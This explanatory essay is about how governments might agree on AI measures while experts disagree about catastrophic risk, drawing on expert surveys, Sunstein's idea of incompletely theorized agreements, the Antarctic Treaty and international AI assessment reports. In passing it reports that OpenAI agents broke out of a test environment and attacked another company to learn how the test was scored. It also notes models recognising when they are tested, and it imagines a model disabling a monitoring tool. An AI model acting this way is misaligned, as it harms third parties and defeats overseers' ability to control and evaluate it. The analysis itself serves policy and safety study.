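# How states could reach agreements on AI while experts disagree about catastrophic risk

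## What experts disagree about and what an agreement needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies sell general-purpose systems that write text and software and answer scientific questions. These systems increasingly work as AI agents, which plan and use tools to pursue a goal with little human supervision. Some people who build or study these systems think later versions could cause a catastrophe, meaning mass death, a lasting loss of human control, or human extinction. Others find the idea implausible, or too remote to base policy on today.

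If AI does pose a catastrophic risk, no government can deal with it alone. A country that bans a dangerous kind of system is still exposed to the same system built elsewhere, and may fall behind its rivals, which is why international agreements have been proposed. But governments usually want scientists to confirm that a danger is real before they accept burdensome obligations to address it, and scientists are split on AI. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment for governments, calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may lock in bad rules, but if they wait for proof, they may have no protection when the harm comes.

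### Four claims in one dispute

Experts can disagree about four separate questions on AI risk: whether a catastrophe is possible, how likely it is, when it could come, and what would prevent it. Someone can be sure that a catastrophe is possible without knowing how likely it is. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of modern AI, told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade seemed a reasonable estimate. In the same interview, quoted in IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he added that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

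Experts come closest to agreement on whether an AI catastrophe is possible. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which AI researchers and public figures signed in 2023, ranks extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. It is one sentence long and contains no probability, date or measure, which probably helped attract signatures. In the Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim*, Katja Grace, who runs surveys of AI researchers, calls a general belief in a non-minuscule risk "much more telling than the exact percentage risk".

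Even a claim that catastrophe is possible needs to specify which catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes the collapse of civilisation from extinction, because a process that wrecked the world's institutions would still need some further mechanism to kill all the survivors. Someone can therefore accept that AI might kill a billion people and still think extinction very unlikely.

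Individual researchers' estimates are also hard to compare, because they don't all specify the same period or assumptions. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, lists two higher figures. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, says about 50% and gives no period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly says 70% within three years, assuming that nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown. Williams's estimate might fall a long way if governments acted, so it shouldn't be compared directly with Irving's.

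### What the surveys show

AI Impacts, a research group that has polled AI researchers since 2016, ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the group wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at six leading venues for AI research. The group received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, and analysed 1,580 of them after removing replies from people it had invited by mistake.

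In the general question on catastrophe, respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in the 2023 round, and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

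A median of 10% can hide wide disagreement. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that 1,321 researchers answered the same question in 2023, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0% to 70%. Kauk also put the question to 241 language models. Their answers clustered around 10%, and he warns that AI systems may convey a consensus that humans do not have.

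There are good reasons to distrust the exact figures. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to take part in the 2023 round but declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". If others declined for the same reason, the sample overrepresents researchers who are worried about AI risk. AI Impacts' *FAQ* addresses a different concern, that only a few self-selected respondents answered questions about extinction. It explains that the group assigned questions at random and that nearly every respondent received one that mentioned extinction. This answers that concern, but random assignment among participants cannot correct for the nine in ten invitees who never replied. The sample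 probably also underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, since those companies publish less and less at the six venues.

Forecast dates depend heavily on how the question is worded. Respondents gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave 2098. The two outcomes sound nearly alike, and AI Impacts has no clear explanation for the 56-year gap.

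The respondents split almost evenly on prevention. When asked which global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. Half of the sample saw at least a 10% chance of disaster, but only a third wanted to slow down, while 72% supported more safety research. A government that waits for experts to agree on the size of the danger may therefore find that they still disagree about how to prevent it.

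*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a second large study, which used the Delphi method: experts rate risks anonymously, read one another's reasoning and revise their ratings. In three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts judged 24 risks. For 18 of these risks, the experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 above 10% if governments and companies added no new safeguards. These percentages are not comparable with the extinction figures, because an outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths or financial losses above $100 billion.

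IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the experts still put five risks above 10% even with practical, affordable safeguards in place. They also disagreed when asked for their three main concerns, and the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, drew only 26.8%. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes the panel as including corporate risk practitioners and staff of national AI safety institutes. People who work on risk for a living may rate it higher than other AI researchers would.

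Both studies collected their answers before summer 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked another company during a test. The news site Cybernews ran a smaller poll afterwards, questioning 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4% of them found it very plausible that an AI system able to improve itself could pose a major risk to humanity within five years, while 33.3% found it somewhat plausible and 7.8% not plausible at all. The sample is too small to show a trend, but the answers fit the older pattern, in which few experts rule the danger out.

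More discussion might close only part of the gap. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, separated the variation in expert forecasts about AI into disagreement between experts and the uncertainty each expert reports about their own forecast. Each accounted for roughly half, so much of the uncertainty would remain even if every panellist adopted the same central view.

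### Why experts differ over loss of control

The most contested route to catastrophe is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Bengio and colleagues note that experts differ greatly on how likely this is. They trace the differences to disputes over capabilities (what future systems will be able to do), propensities (what they will tend to do) and deployment (where people will use them, and with what powers).

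Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026, based on evidence published before December 2025, that current systems were not yet capable of posing this risk, though they were getting better at working on their own. Sceptics doubt that AI will improve enough to become dangerous. In the Cybernews poll, 52.4% thought that AI would need a fundamental breakthrough to match a well-trained human across most intellectual tasks, and most forecasts from Murphy and colleagues' panel fall far short of what the heads of AI companies predict. But Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that nothing stops progress at the human level. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near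 term".

The dispute over propensities is about whether capable systems would act against the people who run them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that the goals engineers specify in training will not be the ones that guide a system once it can rewrite itself, and say that engineers cannot inspect what a trained network plans to do. The best-known recent evidence is consistent with both sides' views. In July 2026 about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, mainly to find out how the test was scored, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. The attack is worrying because the agents broke out of a closed environment and worked together against a third party, but a sceptic can answer that they were trying to score well on the task their makers had set, and that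 the environment should have held them.

Experts also disagree about how quickly people will hand decisions to AI as they deploy it. David Krueger, who heads the non-profit organisation Evitable, told the Los Angeles Times that society is giving AI more and more power by delegating decisions to it, including whom to kill in war. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades, as earlier general technologies did, which they think will give institutions time to keep control of it. This may be the most useful of the three disputes for an agreement, because states can regulate what they let AI systems access and so change the risk that the experts are arguing about.

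Yoshua Bengio, who has compared the present course of AI to Russian roulette, chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, and Narayanan and Kapoor contributed to it. They were able to work on one text about what is known even though they disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is.

### What each form of agreement asks of states

A treaty is the most demanding kind of agreement. It binds its parties under international law, and in many countries the government must then win a vote at home. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators present have to consent. If a state breaks a treaty, the other parties have legal grounds to respond. Treaties can also provide for inspections, regular meetings and amendment procedures.

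A political declaration states leaders' common aims but creates no legal duty, so a government that later ignores those aims risks at most some damage to its reputation. One example is the Bletchley Declaration, which governments issued at the first AI Safety Summit in 2023. It recognised that particular safety risks arise at the frontier of AI but did not commit governments to any limits. Even so, the same summit gave the mandate for the *International AI Safety Report*.

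Governments or individual ministries use a memorandum of understanding to record what each will do, such as exchanging data or opening an emergency channel. They usually word it to avoid legal obligation, so no parliament needs to vote on it and a new government can drop it quickly. At a lower level, agencies and laboratories make technical arrangements for test procedures, incident report formats or hotline staffing. These require money, working time and some disclosure of what each side knows, but almost no shared view of the danger.

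An agreement's form is a poor guide to how much it commits a state to. A treaty may only require its parties to consult one another, while a memorandum can give foreign staff access to a laboratory. It is better to judge an agreement by what a state gives up that it would otherwise have kept.

### Whether an agreement needs consensus

Expert consensus should help by giving governments a shared aim, support at home, and a standard for judging whether others comply. Whether an agreement can do without one of these advantages depends on which one is missing.

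Take the shared aim. Suppose that a measure costs a state an amount *c*, that a catastrophe would cost it *L*, and that the measure removes a fraction *r* of the risk. A state that puts the probability of catastrophe at *p* gains from the measure when

*p* × *r* × *L* > *c*, that is, when *p* > *c* / (*rL*).

States can agree on a measure if their estimates of *p* fall on the same side of its threshold, even if those estimates differ widely. If a measure is worth adopting at any risk above 1%, a government that puts the risk at 2% and one that puts it at 50% should both want it. If a higher cost raised the threshold to 10%, the first government would no longer want the measure. If governments' estimates were distributed like those of the AI Impacts respondents, about half of governments would accept a measure with a threshold of 10%, and about a quarter would accept one with a threshold of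 25%. Disagreement about likelihood therefore makes it only slightly harder to agree on cheap measures, but much harder to agree on expensive ones, such as a long halt to development.

The sum is too simple. Even if states agreed about the danger, they would still disagree about *r*, which is the dispute over prevention again, and each would still want the others to bear the cost.

Domestic support for restricting AI can exist without expert consensus. In a Politico poll of 2,064 American adults in mid-September 2026, 48% favoured a pause in AI development and 31% wanted it to continue, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that most of the American national security professionals it surveyed put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of global AI leadership.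 The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, supported that survey, and the Politico poll was taken during a week of alarming headlines. Such support may also be shallow. A treaty has to survive opponents with money at stake, who can cite experts of their own while experts are divided. Regardless of the polls, President Trump rejected a proposed ban on superintelligence on the ground that America should lead the race. It seems that modest measures can win enough domestic support without expert consensus, but that this is much harder for costly ones.

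To judge compliance, the parties need to agree on a measurement. Inspectors can check whether a state reported an incident within two days without taking a view on the risk of extinction. But if a duty depends on a disputed term, such as "dangerous" in a promise not to release dangerous systems, experts who disagree about the term will also disagree about who has broken the rules. Technical tests do not yet settle such disputes. Bengio and colleagues warn that test results before release do not reliably predict how models behave afterwards, and that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

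### Three tests for historical cases

Supporters of an agreement on AI often cite earlier agreements on weapons, pollution or trade that states reached despite scientific doubt. Such a precedent is relevant to AI only to the extent that it meets three tests: states agreed before the evidence settled the dispute, the agreement restrained something that a party wanted to do and could have done, and it led to a stronger agreement later.

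The second test is needed because, as argued above, states divided over a danger will sign agreements that require little of them, so a long list of signatures may mean only that no state gave anything up. The third test matters because weak agreements are usually defended as first steps. Even when a stronger treaty follows, the weak one may not have led to it. New evidence or a cheaper substitute for the banned product may have contributed more.

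All three tests rely on cases that overrepresent success, because agreements that states reached are usually better documented than talks that collapsed early or that no government dared to propose. If twenty attempts to agree under uncertainty produced three treaties, a study of only those three would describe a method that had never failed. Hindsight also distorts the record. Once a scientific question has an answer, the people who doubted it look fewer and less serious than they did at the time, which makes it hard to tell how open the dispute was when negotiations began. The successes can show that agreement during a dispute is possible but not how often it happens, so a well-documented failure under similar conditions is better evidence than one more success.

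## Agreeing on measures without agreeing on reasons

Governments that disagree about how dangerous AI is may still want the same rule for different reasons, so they don't have to persuade each other. For example, two governments could require AI companies to report the theft of a model, one because it fears the thieves would lose control of the system and the other because it wants to protect an industry.

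The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorized agreement. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), he defined it as one in which the participants agree on a result and on fairly narrow reasons for it, but need not agree on any fundamental principle. He was writing mainly about law, where judges must decide cases even when they disagree about an abstraction, so they turn to something more particular and offer only as much theory as the decision needs. *Dworkin, Determinacy and the War on Terror* (2013), a legal blog post, gives the example of people who agree that Sheila is the best person for a job without agreeing on what makes an ideal candidate.

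Parties to an incompletely theorized agreement may each get exactly the rule they would have chosen alone, whereas in a compromise each side gives up part of what it wants.

It also requires less than what the philosopher John Rawls called an overlapping consensus, in which citizens with different religions and philosophies accept the same principles of justice, each for reasons drawn from their own beliefs. Governments that agree on an AI rule need not share any principle. Rawls would have seen this as a weakness. He argued in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* that an arrangement based only on self-interest or group interest cannot be stable, because it depends on circumstances that happen to favour it. He was writing about constitutional democracies, but the warning also applies to states, because a government whose own reason for a rule disappears has little else to keep it in the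 agreement.

Deliberately vague wording is almost the reverse of what Sunstein first described. Negotiators who settle on "AI must be safe" agree on a phrase but leave open what anyone has to do. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (2007), Sunstein later counted agreement on abstract formulas, such as freedom of speech, as another kind of incompletely theorized agreement, and thought it crucial for making constitutions. Keeping the two kinds separate is useful for AI, because a government that signs an abstract formula does not yet know what it has given up.

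### Stix and Maas's argument

In 2021 Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied Sunstein's idea to people working on AI policy, who seemed to be splitting into two camps. One camp worried about near-term problems such as biased algorithms and surveillance, and the other about far more capable systems that might come later. Stix and Maas thought the camps should support shared policies and set aside their deeper disagreement, provided the disagreement looked intractable and the practical problem was urgent.

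Stix and Maas start from the premise that the camps have different reasons for wanting policies. People can disagree about how probable a risk must be before it justifies action, whether the failures of today's systems are small versions of later ones, and whether rules written now will still matter once the technology has changed. Stix and Maas suspected that people exaggerate these differences. This doesn't weaken their argument, because camps that are closer than they look should find it easier to agree on measures.

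The argument also depends on some measures serving both camps, and Stix and Maas gave four examples. Norms for publishing AI research that others could misuse would help limit crime and disinformation today and the open release of dangerous systems later. International rules on military AI already had supporters in both camps. Measures against AI-made disinformation would protect the informed public debate that any later policy depends on. Limits on AI systems that monitor or manipulate people would protect citizens now and make it harder for one group to impose its values on society permanently.

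A more recent exchange supports this premise. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly, while the forecasters behind *AI 2027* expect it to transform the world within a decade. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor explained why it is hard to find a middle ground between the two views. Yet *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), a joint article with three of those forecasters, supported independent audits and transparency from developers. The two sides looked for measures that made sense under either forecast instead of compromising on the forecast itself.

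The remaining premise is that people can cooperate without agreeing on their reasons. Stix and Maas supported it with historical examples. They argued that a public quarrel in the early 2000s damaged nanotechnology, whereas biologists at Asilomar in 1975 set shared standards for recombinant DNA research, and scientists who opposed missile defences helped bring about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. These cases suggest that united experts have more influence than divided ones. They are weaker evidence that experts can unite without common reasons, because the opponents of missile defence shared a theory of how such defences would affect nuclear deterrence.

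States would face a further difficulty because they would be restricting themselves, and each would be watching whether its rivals did the same. The expert camps Stix and Maas describe were trying to influence governments and gave up little by working together.

Stix and Maas admitted that parties who never examine what divides them cannot easily tell where their agreement will break down. They also admitted that the agreement is a stopgap, and that by ending discussion early it may lock in one policy when more discussion would have led everyone to prefer another. Others can also dispute that the problem is urgent or that the disagreement is intractable. Stix and Maas most wanted to avoid an agreement on vague principles, which would end the debate over principles without producing a policy. To prevent this, they proposed tying any agreement to concrete measures, such as a certification scheme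 with named safety tests.

### The Universal Declaration of Human Rights

Stix and Maas count the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in December 1948, as an achievement of this method. The best-known account of how it worked comes from the French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain. In his story, quoted in Angelus News' *How a Catholic thinker made human rights universal*, someone was astonished that supporters of violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights. The supporters replied that "we agree on these rights provided we are not asked why".

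However, the historian Samuel Moyn explains in the Centre for Public Christianity's *On the champions of human rights* that Maritain had no direct part in making the Declaration, and *Una introducción a la relación entre Jacques Maritain y algunos redactores nucleares* (Pallares Yabur, 2018) calls his role in the drafting marginal. Maritain's story seems to come from his work promoting a separate report on human rights by UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural organisation, so it is better evidence of what intellectuals could accept than of what diplomats did.

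The diplomats who negotiated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights disagreed deeply. According to First Things' *Human Dignity, Human Rights*, the United Nations then had almost sixty members, who shared no single theory of human nature. But the drafting may not have been neutral between theories. John Humphrey, the Canadian who compiled the first drafts, recalled that Catholics dominated the debates, with communists "a poor second". According to Angelus News, natural law, the doctrine that moral rules follow from human nature, prevailed to a surprising degree. If so, the diplomats arrived at the text partly because one camp won the argument, and not only because everyone avoided it.

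States adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights while they still disagreed about the reasons for those rights, although eight abstained, including the Soviet Union, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. The Declaration restrained governments very little because it created no legal duties. It did lead to two binding covenants on the same rights, but the General Assembly did not adopt them until 1966, eighteen years later. The old dispute returned when governments had to turn the rights into obligations. They wrote two covenants because Western and communist governments could not agree on whether economic and social rights should create the same duties as civil and political ones.

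### The Antarctic Treaty

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 set aside a territorial dispute more formally. Arctic Portal's *International Agreements* lists seven signatories with territorial claims, some overlapping: Argentina, Australia, Chile, France, New Zealand, Norway and the United Kingdom. Other states recognised no claims. The United States and the Soviet Union made none but maintained that they had a basis for one.

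Article IV protects all of these positions. A state that signs neither renounces its own claim nor recognises anyone else's. While the treaty is in force, nothing a state does can support or weaken a claim, and no state may make a new claim or enlarge an old one. Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty (2020) describes this as preserving the status quo, but it also removes a source of rivalry. Without Article IV, a state that built a research station might later cite it as proof of ownership, and a claimant that admitted foreign inspectors might seem to concede that it had no authority over the land. Article IV removes both risks, so the parties can cooperate without deciding who owns what.

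The Antarctic Treaty did restrain its parties. It reserves the continent for peaceful purposes, opens every station to inspection at any time, and prohibits nuclear explosions and the disposal of radioactive waste there (United Nations, 1961). The encyclopedia article *Antarctic Treaty System* calls it the first arms control agreement of the Cold War. Accepting inspection was a real concession by the Soviet Union, which was then resisting intrusive inspection in talks on a nuclear test ban. Still, Antarctica had no native population and no minerals that anyone could mine at a profit, so governments had less to lose there than almost anywhere else.

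The parties kept meeting and concluded stronger agreements: conventions on seals in 1972 and marine life in 1980, then a protocol in 1991 that bans mining. The protocol supplements the treaty, so the link between the early agreement and the later one is fairly clear. Antarctica and the Declaration both do well on the first of the three tests, but Antarctica is a much better precedent on the other two.

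An AI agreement could copy Article IV by including a clause that joining a testing scheme is not an admission that AI could cause extinction, and that accepting a mild rule is not a concession that mild rules are enough. That would make it easier for governments on both sides to sign. But in neither historical case were governments arguing about whether a danger existed. Ownership of Antarctica was a legal question, and the parties could agree that events on the ground would have no bearing on it. Governments that disagree about AI disagree about a fact, and a more capable system could change what each of them believes regardless of what they signed.

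### Testing before release

Mandatory testing of AI models before release may be the measure best suited to this kind of agreement. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article published by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, calls testing the strongest point of agreement among the major powers, but its evidence is more mixed. In June 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days of access to certain models before release, and the order rejects mandatory licensing. The article's Chinese and Emirati examples include frameworks from a laboratory, Shanghai AI Lab, and a company, G42. The European Union's AI Act does impose legal obligations on the most capable general-purpose models.

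Suppose three governments are negotiating a mandatory rule for AI models. One worries about extinction and wants to learn, before anyone relies on a model, whether it could escape human control. Another worries about cyberattacks and wants time to repair the weaknesses that a model can find in power grids and banks. The third worries about domestic order and wants to know whether a model could manipulate the public or help people organise unrest. All three would sign a general requirement to test models before release, but they would disagree about the details.

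| Main worry | What to test | What should block release | When the rule may lapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Whether the model evades oversight, misleads its testers or speeds up AI research | Any serious sign that its developer could lose control of it, even if the evidence is uncertain | When researchers can show that such systems stay under control |
| Cyberattack | Whether the model can find and exploit weaknesses in real software | Attack skills that defenders cannot counter in time | When defences have caught up, or when a rival that skips the tests is pulling ahead |
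| Domestic order | Whether the model produces effective propaganda or material that the government forbids | Filters on the public version that fail too often | When the authorities can control the material in some other way |

Testers can handle some of these differences by running more tests, but others are real conflicts. A government worried about extinction would want tests before the developer uses a model internally, because a system could escape control without going on sale. If a model fails, a government worried about cyberattacks might want to keep it for its own intelligence services, which would do little to reassure a government worried about losing control of it. A democracy may refuse to take part if tests meant to protect domestic order check whether a model criticises the ruling party.

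In the previous section's inequality, a government that puts the risk of extinction at zero can still want testing, because it can fill in *p* and *L* for the harm it does fear. But *r*, the fraction of the risk that testing removes, depends on what the testers look for. Suppose one government fears cyberattacks, another extinction and a third threats to domestic order, and each expects a loss (*p* × *L*) of 100 units from the harm it fears. Cyber tests alone cost each government 5 units and remove 10% of the cyber risk, 1% of the extinction risk and none of the risk to domestic order. Only the government worried about cyberattacks gains, by 5 units. A broader set of tests costs each government 7 units and removes 8% of each risk, so all three gain, but only by 1 unit each. Governments with different reasons for testing may therefore have to pay for tests they do not care about, and if the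 set becomes too expensive, one of them will leave the agreement.

The three governments' different reasons should make the rule last longer than one that rests on extinction risk alone, because no single discovery is likely to remove all three reasons at once. But if each government stays only while the others do, the rule will last only until one of them loses its reason. For example, a government could leave once it had secured its networks, causing the others to leave too.

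The three could most easily agree on a procedure. Developers would notify governments before release, give them access to the model for a fixed period and share the results of a common set of tests. Each government would decide for itself whether to allow the model on its market. This would give all three useful information but restrain little, because no government would have to block a model.

### When the dispute returns

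Any stronger rule needs someone to interpret it. For example, a rule might block models with "dangerous capabilities", and a new model might pass every cyber test but switch off a monitoring tool in one run out of a hundred. A government worried about extinction would want to block the model, while one worried about cyberattacks might allow its release and have the fault fixed later. To settle the disagreement, they would have to discuss the rule's purpose, which they had agreed not to do.

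The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin raised a similar objection to Sunstein in 1997. He argued that judges cannot know in advance how much theory a case will need, because any challenge to a narrow reason may force them to defend it with a broader one.

Under Sunstein's approach, governments that disagree about what "dangerous" means may still agree on what to do in a specific case. They could agree that the developer should repair the fault in this model, that the testers should then repeat their runs, and that release should wait for the results. That decision can serve as a precedent for later ones without anyone stating a general principle. Sunstein also thinks that deciding this way lets people who disagree deeply show one another respect.

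The reply works well for courts, which must reach a decision and can usually make the losing side obey it. States have no such court for AI. If they cannot agree about a particular model, there is no joint decision, and the government where the developer is based will probably do as it likes. A binding rule on testing would therefore need either a body that can decide individual cases or pass marks concrete enough to leave few cases in dispute. Governments may find either of these harder to agree on than the tests.

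## Agreeing on a limited set of scientific findings

Governments that cannot agree on whether an AI model is dangerous might still agree on what researchers have observed about it. A scientific assessment tries to help them agree by having appointed experts write down what they know, what they dispute and where they lack evidence. Governments can then negotiate from the same text even if they draw different conclusions from it.

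Bengio and colleagues published the second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* in February 2026. That July, a new panel of scientists published the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*.

### How experts who disagree write one text

How much disagreement appears in the final text depends on who has to approve it. The best-known model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. Scientists write its long reports, but representatives of 195 governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*). A government that has approved a sentence cannot easily dismiss it later. But the process usually takes five to seven years, and critics have accused the IPCC of making its predictions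 too optimistic in order to reach a political compromise.

Governments cannot veto wording in either of the AI reports. For the *International AI Safety Report*, more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to an advisory panel. The report lists China among these countries, but not the United States. The nominees commented on a draft, as did senior researchers, civil society groups and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. A writing team of more than 30 people, led by Yoshua Bengio, then decided which comments to accept. Over 100 experts took part in total, but according to the report's disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent the views of any of them, including Bengio.

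A nominee who loses an argument can still record an objection. Pouget and colleagues report that the Irish representative did this in the 2024 interim edition, noting concern that its general tone was "excessively negative". When dissent is recorded, the writers can publish without unanimity and readers can see what the objection was.

More often, the writers find wording that both sides can accept. They can report the dispute itself. Economists who disagree about whether AI will destroy jobs can all accept a sentence saying that they disagree, and the report by Bengio and colleagues includes one. They can also list several outcomes without ranking them. The same report treats a slowdown, steady progress and a dramatic acceleration as all plausible by 2030.

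A third way is to use tentative wording. The United Nations panel writes that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Researchers with very different estimates of the risk can all sign that sentence, because they only have to agree that a catastrophe is possible.

### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 through resolution 79/325. Secretary-General António Guterres recommended 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026 to three-year terms. The vote was 117 to 2, according to the UN meeting record, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The United States requested the recorded vote and objected strongly to the panel's creation, according to Digital Watch's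 *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The panel still includes two Americans, along with two members from China and one from Russia. All members serve in a personal capacity and have promised not to take instructions from any government.

The panel first met in March 2026 and finished a report by 1 July. Its co-chair Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist, told a United Nations press briefing that the members wrote it in about a month and a half. They describe the text as "a broad consensus" and do not expect any member to endorse every point. The report does not identify who disagreed with what, so governments cannot tell how many members doubted a particular sentence.

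| | *International AI Safety Report* 2026 | UN panel's preliminary report |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | More than 30 writers, led by Bengio | 40 panel members, with Bengio and Ressa as co-chairs |
| What governments do | Nominate experts who comment on a draft | Vote on the membership |
| Do governments approve the wording? | No | No |
| Subject | "Emerging risks" from the most capable general-purpose AI | Benefits and risks of AI outside the military |
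| Policy recommendations | None | None |

The two reports now differ more in scope. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, but the 2026 edition dropped these to concentrate on the risks that scientists understand least. The UN panel took on health, education, farming, jobs and children's rights as well as safety. Pouget and colleagues had foreseen that a narrow report may frustrate countries that worry more about missing the benefits of AI, while a broad one takes longer to write and gives governments more to disagree about.

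Pouget and colleagues proposed two reports. The UN would write a broad one together with governments, as the IPCC does, and independent scientists would write an annual one on advanced AI. There are now two reports, but independent scientists write both. Pouget and colleagues had warned against this because they thought a scientist-led UN report might dilute the material on risk and still lack the legitimacy that comes from involving governments.

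Bengio defended leaving recommendations out of the report at the United Nations briefing. He argued that mixing facts with preferences distorts the facts, and gave the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries as an example. Ressa added that leaving out recommendations makes the report usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila.

### What both reports find

Both reports state the following firmly:

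- AI systems are improving quickly, although they remain unreliable.
- Criminals already use AI in cyberattacks, and people use it to make sexual images of others without their consent.
- Leading models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them.
- A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, cannot take them back, and users can then remove the safeguards.
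- People in poorer regions use AI much less than people in rich countries.

Both leave these questions open:

- How long will rapid progress continue?
- How much does AI help someone who wants to make a biological weapon?
- Will AI reduce employment overall?
- How likely are people to lose control of AI systems?

The two reports differ in emphasis on loss of control. Bengio and colleagues offer the reassurance that current systems lack the necessary capabilities. The UN panel, writing five months later, does not repeat this. It warns that the risk grows as people give AI agents more freedom to act, and that no reliable methods exist for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. The change may reflect AI progress in those months, or only a different group of authors.

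The overlap between the lists is weaker evidence than it looks because the reports are not independent. Bengio leads the *International AI Safety Report* and co-chairs the UN panel. Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf advised on the former and also sit on the panel. The panel's report cites the *International AI Safety Report* several times and borrows its term "evidence dilemma".

The open questions are also the ones that matter most for an agreement that requires sacrifices. The UN panel gives no figure for the probability of catastrophe (*p* in the earlier inequality). It also says little about how much of the risk a measure would remove (*r*), since it found more than 40 types of governance instrument in use but only thin evidence that they work. The firm findings are more useful for designing a measure than for deciding whether to adopt it. For example, if negotiators all accept that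 models can recognise when they are being tested, they should at least not write a treaty under which passing one test counts as proof that a model is safe.

### What governments did with the UN report

Resolution 79/325 also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments are supposed to discuss the policy questions that the panel does not address. The first dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026, five days after the panel's report came out. The programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* set aside an hour on the first morning for the panel to present its findings, before the governments' session.

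CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants over the two days, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. IISD, a research institute that reports on UN meetings, says Guterres named four priorities: safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. Participants called science-based collaboration the foundation for dealing with problems of trust and access.

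The Dialogue ended with a summary by its co-chairs, which governments had not negotiated. CADE identifies its recurring themes as unequal access to AI, capacity and infrastructure, human rights, children, and international cooperation. Loss of control is not among them, although the panel had just described it to the delegates. Most countries cannot build frontier models, so it makes sense that they spent their time on access to the technology. But the panel's most alarming findings have not yet led governments to agree on anything.

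One meeting is weak evidence about a process that is meant to be annual. The United Nations (2026) expects the panel's first comprehensive report in 2027, and the next Dialogue is due in New York in May of that year.

### The radiation committee

The UN has used this kind of assessment before on a subject that was both dangerous and secret. The General Assembly created the Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation in December 1955, when fallout from American, Soviet and British bomb tests was alarming people far from the test sites. Fifteen states, including all three that were testing bombs, each appointed a scientist as their representative.

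The Assembly asked the committee to gather radiation measurements from around the world and to recommend uniform ways of taking samples and counting radioactivity. This helped the members agree, because scientists from rival countries could compare results without first settling what the results meant for health. The committee's first report, in 1958, described how much radioactive material the tests had spread and where it had gone.

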